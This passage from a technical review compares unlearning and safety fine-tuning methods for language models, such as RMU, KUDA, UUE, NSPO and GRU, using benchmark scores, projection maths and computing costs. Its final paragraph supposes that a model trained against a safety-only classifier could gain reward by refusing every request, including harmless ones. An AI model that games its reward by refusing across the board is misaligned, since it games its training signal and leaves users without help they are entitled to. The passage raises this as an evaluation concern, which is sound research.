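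The results for the larger Yi-34B have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues list RMU's scores as 51.2 on biology, 29.0 on cybersecurity and 70.6 on MMLU. The last two match the WMDP paper, but that paper gives 30.7 for biology. If the UUE team copied its figures from there, the 51.2 is probably an error. A lower biology score is better, so UUE's 45.2 beats 51.2 but is far worse than 30.7. The matching MMLU score also suggests that the Yi results use all 57 subjects, unlike the Zephyr results.

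On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UUE scored lower than RMU on both hazards and slightly higher on MMLU (59.0 against 57.2). This lead may be real, but it also depends on the UUE team's own run of RMU. The same doubt applies to the baselines in the NSRU study, where RMU reduced Zephyr's MMLU score to 23.0.

### Comparisons at similar levels of forgetting

The fairest test on hazardous knowledge is the harder WMDP task from the KUDA paper, in which the texts to be retained are similar to the hazardous ones. Fang and colleagues tuned RMU and KUDA until both removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge. RMU scored 33.2 on biology and 26.6 on cybersecurity, and KUDA scored 32.0 and 26.5. After unlearning, KUDA scored 54.5 on MMLU and RMU scored 51.9.

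The retain data mattered at least as much as the method. With Wikipedia text, RMU lost 1.2 points on MMLU and KUDA lost 1.0, but with the neighbouring texts, RMU lost 6.3 and KUDA lost 3.6. KUDA therefore had a clear lead on Zephyr only when the retained and hazardous texts were similar, which is where a constraint should help most. However, the team reported only the overall MMLU score for this test, so it is unclear whether KUDA preserved performance in virology and computer security. KUDA's ablation also suggests that its lead depends on combining its loss with the projection.

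KUDA had a larger advantage on MUSE-News, where the articles to forget and the articles to keep are a random split of BBC news, so the two sets don't differ in subject. The original model scored 55.0 on questions about the retained articles. After unlearning, it scored 53.1 with KUDA, 41.3 with NPO and 39.0 with RMU. KUDA also removed far more of the material to be forgotten than either, so weaker forgetting cannot explain its better retention. On the Harry Potter task, KUDA's lead over RMU on retained material was smaller, at 62.0 to 58.4.

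In the UUE paper, UUE and ME+GD forget similar amounts on TOFU when Llama-2-7B has to forget 5% of the invented authors. ME+GD is a form of fine-tuning that makes the model's predictions on forgotten questions more uncertain. Overlap with the old answers was 0.495 for ME+GD and 0.482 for UUE. For retained authors, UUE scored 0.889 and ME+GD 0.852, compared with 0.982 before unlearning. UUE has a modest advantage here, helped by a retain set that contains questions much like those in the test.

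### Projecting the gradient during safety training

KUDA, NSRU and ZeroUnlearn-GD apply a null-space projector to training gradients, so editing and fine-tuning are not entirely separate approaches. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, which uses the same idea to train models to give safer replies, a task with no forget set.

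NSPO builds on a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes several replies, and a separate safety classifier gives each one a reward r_i. GRPO compares every reply with the rest of its group,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and makes replies with a positive A_i more likely. It normally adds a penalty, known as a KL penalty, when the model's predictions move too far from those of the original model. NSPO drops this penalty and projects the gradient instead.

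Let G be the gradient of the safety loss for a weight matrix W, and let P be the projector computed from general text. A training step of size η then gives

W' = W − ηGP.

If PK_R = 0 for the retained keys K_R, then W'K_R = WK_R, as in the general method. The step also still improves safety to first order, because the safety loss changes by approximately

−η⟨G, GP⟩ = −η‖GP‖²,

which is never positive. If the projector deletes most of the gradient, however, ‖GP‖ is small and training hardly makes progress.

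Niu and colleagues conclude that these updates do not degrade general capabilities. Their proof, however, covers only the sampled text and an exact null space. In practice, they keep every direction with an eigenvalue up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and compute the projector from 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks.

The safety training used about 11,000 examples, 40% of the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The table compares NSPO with DPO trained on the same dataset's safety labels, and with W-DOOR and BFPO, which mix general data into safety training. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often the model gives a harmful reply, so lower scores are better. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and AlpacaEval tests how well the model follows instructions.

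| Model | Version | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 27.6 | 13.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 5.7 | 14.8 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 22.9 | 10.7 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | W-DOOR | 2.8 | 30.5 | 62.5 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 28.1 | 13.1 | 97.2 |
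| Llama 3 8B | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 27.1 | 13.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 24.1 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 18.3 | 40.9 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 70.3 | 57.9 | 37.2 | 22.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 71.7 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 24.4 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 94.3 |

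NSPO made both models much safer and left mathematics and programming almost unchanged. Its largest loss in the table was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval. BFPO preserved general ability equally well, and slightly better on several tests, but reduced harmful replies much less. The team ran the competing methods with their official scripts, so some might have done better with more tuning.

An ablation gives the clearest evidence that the projection helps. GRPO without the KL penalty made the models safe, but they lost much of their general ability. Adding the penalty restored that ability but removed much of the safety gain. NSPO kept most of both. It differs from GRPO without the penalty only in the projection, so the projection probably caused the improvement.

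NSPO also changed the weights more than GRPO did, with or without the penalty, but it moved the model's internal vectors for general prompts less than GRPO without the penalty did. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor measure of its side effects, as the worked example in the first section showed.

The projector has the same trade-offs here as in unlearning. Computing it from 2,000 examples instead of 500 preserved more general ability but made the models less safe, and raising the threshold had the opposite effect. Examples from a mixture of subjects protected the models better than examples from a single subject.

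### Correcting only the gradients that conflict

GRU (gradient rectified unlearning) is a milder alternative to a null-space projection. It works with any unlearning loss and changes the gradient only when a step would increase the loss on retained text. With g_f and g_r again for the forgetting and retention gradients, GRU leaves g_f alone if their dot product is zero or positive. If it is negative, GRU uses

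g = g_f − (⟨g_f, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r,

which removes the conflicting part and makes the two gradients perpendicular. This is the smallest correction for which a small step does not raise the retain loss. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains of g_f and forgetting stops until a new batch of examples changes the angle.

GRU protects retained knowledge less than a null-space projection because it constrains only the average retain loss. Suppose two retained examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). If the forgetting gradient is (1, −1), its dot product with the average is zero, so GRU makes no correction. The step lowers the loss on the first example and raises it on the second by the same amount. A projector that covered both examples' keys would keep the layer's output unchanged for each.

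The method also depends on a good estimate of g_r. A single small batch gives a noisy estimate, so Wang and colleagues use a running average of recent gradients and limit the length of each corrected step.

Adding GRU to five fine-tuning methods on TOFU improved both forget quality and model utility in every case. For example, on the task of removing 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, GRU raised the forget quality of gradient ascent, the crudest unlearning method, from about 0.00000004 to 0.03 (natural logarithms of −16.93 and −3.52). UUE's forget quality on the same task was about 0.00000004, so gradient ascent with GRU came much closer to the reference model than UUE did. On WMDP biology, adding GRU to the fine-tuning methods improved or maintained both forgetting and MMLU.

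The GRU paper also has a version for cases without any retain data, called TRU like the unrelated reasoning-based method described earlier. It computes a separate weight change for each forget example and uses the other forget examples as a stand-in for retained text. Those examples contain ordinary grammar and vocabulary that need protection, even though the model has to forget the examples themselves. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 10% of the authors, its utility fell from 0.63 to 0.47 with this version, 0.29 with NPO, and zero with gradient ascent.

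ReGLU, the method in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, uses low-rank fine-tuning. It finds a subspace that the representations of the retained text occupy, uses it to initialize the low-rank matrices, and adds a penalty that pushes their output away from that subspace. This penalty is a soft constraint, whereas NSRU builds the projector into the update itself. ReGLU's updates have rank 32 and apply to matrices in every transformer block.

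The UUE paper cites GRU and ReGLU but does not test against either. They are the most important baselines for UUE because they also use retained text to steer the update. Outperforming NPO or plain gradient ascent does not show that a hard null-space constraint is better than a gradient correction or a well-designed penalty.

### Computing cost

Null-space methods require one-time computation before any weights change. For KUDA on Zephyr, recording the keys took under 3 minutes and decomposing the matrices took almost 10, in addition to the two hours of causal tracing. Projecting the gradients then lengthened each pass through the data by a third, from 4 minutes 28 seconds to 5 minutes 57 seconds. On MUSE-News with Llama-2-7B, the increase was only 8%.

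Projection adds proportionally less time in reinforcement learning, where generating and scoring replies takes most of the time. NSPO's steps took 5% longer than those of GRPO without a KL penalty on Llama and 8% longer on Qwen, and needed about 3 gigabytes more memory. They were also more than 20% faster than steps of ordinary GRPO, probably because NSPO doesn't have to run the original model to compute the penalty.

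UUE was faster than all of the fine-tuning methods in its comparison, which used the small model Phi-1.5 and a forget set of only 40 questions. UUE's one-step formula needs a separate target for each token, so it would take far longer on a large collection of biology papers and saves time mainly when the forget set is small.

Fine-tuning can also need few computing resources. Since RMU uses nothing above layer 7, most of Zephyr's 32 layers don't have to run during training. GRU needs more memory because it stores a running average with one number for every trainable weight, which takes about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. ReGLU trains far fewer values, and its WMDP experiments ran on a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory.

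Finding good settings can take longer than the final run. The grid searched for GRU's two additional settings had 84 combinations. KUDA needs a new search for each model and perhaps for each type of hardware. Published running times usually cover one run with the settings already chosen.

### Damage that MMLU misses

The KUDA and UUE papers use MMLU as their only measure of what a model keeps after losing hazardous knowledge. MMLU only requires a model to rank four letters, which it can do reasonably well even after losing the ability to hold a conversation. In the WMDP paper, Zephyr scored higher on MMLU after unlearning with SCRUB (51.2) than with SSD (40.7), but it scored much lower on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored from 1 to 10 (1.43 with SCRUB and 5.48 with SSD). Zephyr scored 7.33 on MT-Bench before unlearning and 7.10 after RMU.

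MMLU can miss damage to reasoning too. In the NSPO experiments, W-DOOR lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only 1.5 points but halved its MATH score, from 74.8 to 37.2. Its score on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, fell from 37.8 to 15.2. NSPO avoided these large drops, but no comparable results exist for KUDA or UUE after they remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge.

Small error rates matter more in long answers. If an edit causes a mistake the model can't recover from at one token in a thousand, a one-letter answer would be free of such mistakes 99.9% of the time, but a 1,000-token solution only 37% of the time. Current models often write far more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning before they answer.

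Side effects in languages other than English have received little attention. The NSRU study tested whether forgetting carried over to Chinese, Spanish and Russian, but not whether general ability in those languages survived. A projector built from English Wikipedia does not account for the keys that Chinese text produces, so an edit may act on directions that matter for Chinese without changing the results of an English test.

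Excessive refusal is a particular risk for NSPO because its reward comes from a classifier that checks only whether a reply is safe. A model could therefore get a high reward by refusing every request. The scores on mathematics, programming and AlpacaEval show that the model does not refuse everything, but they do not show how it handles harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. None of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison tests this.
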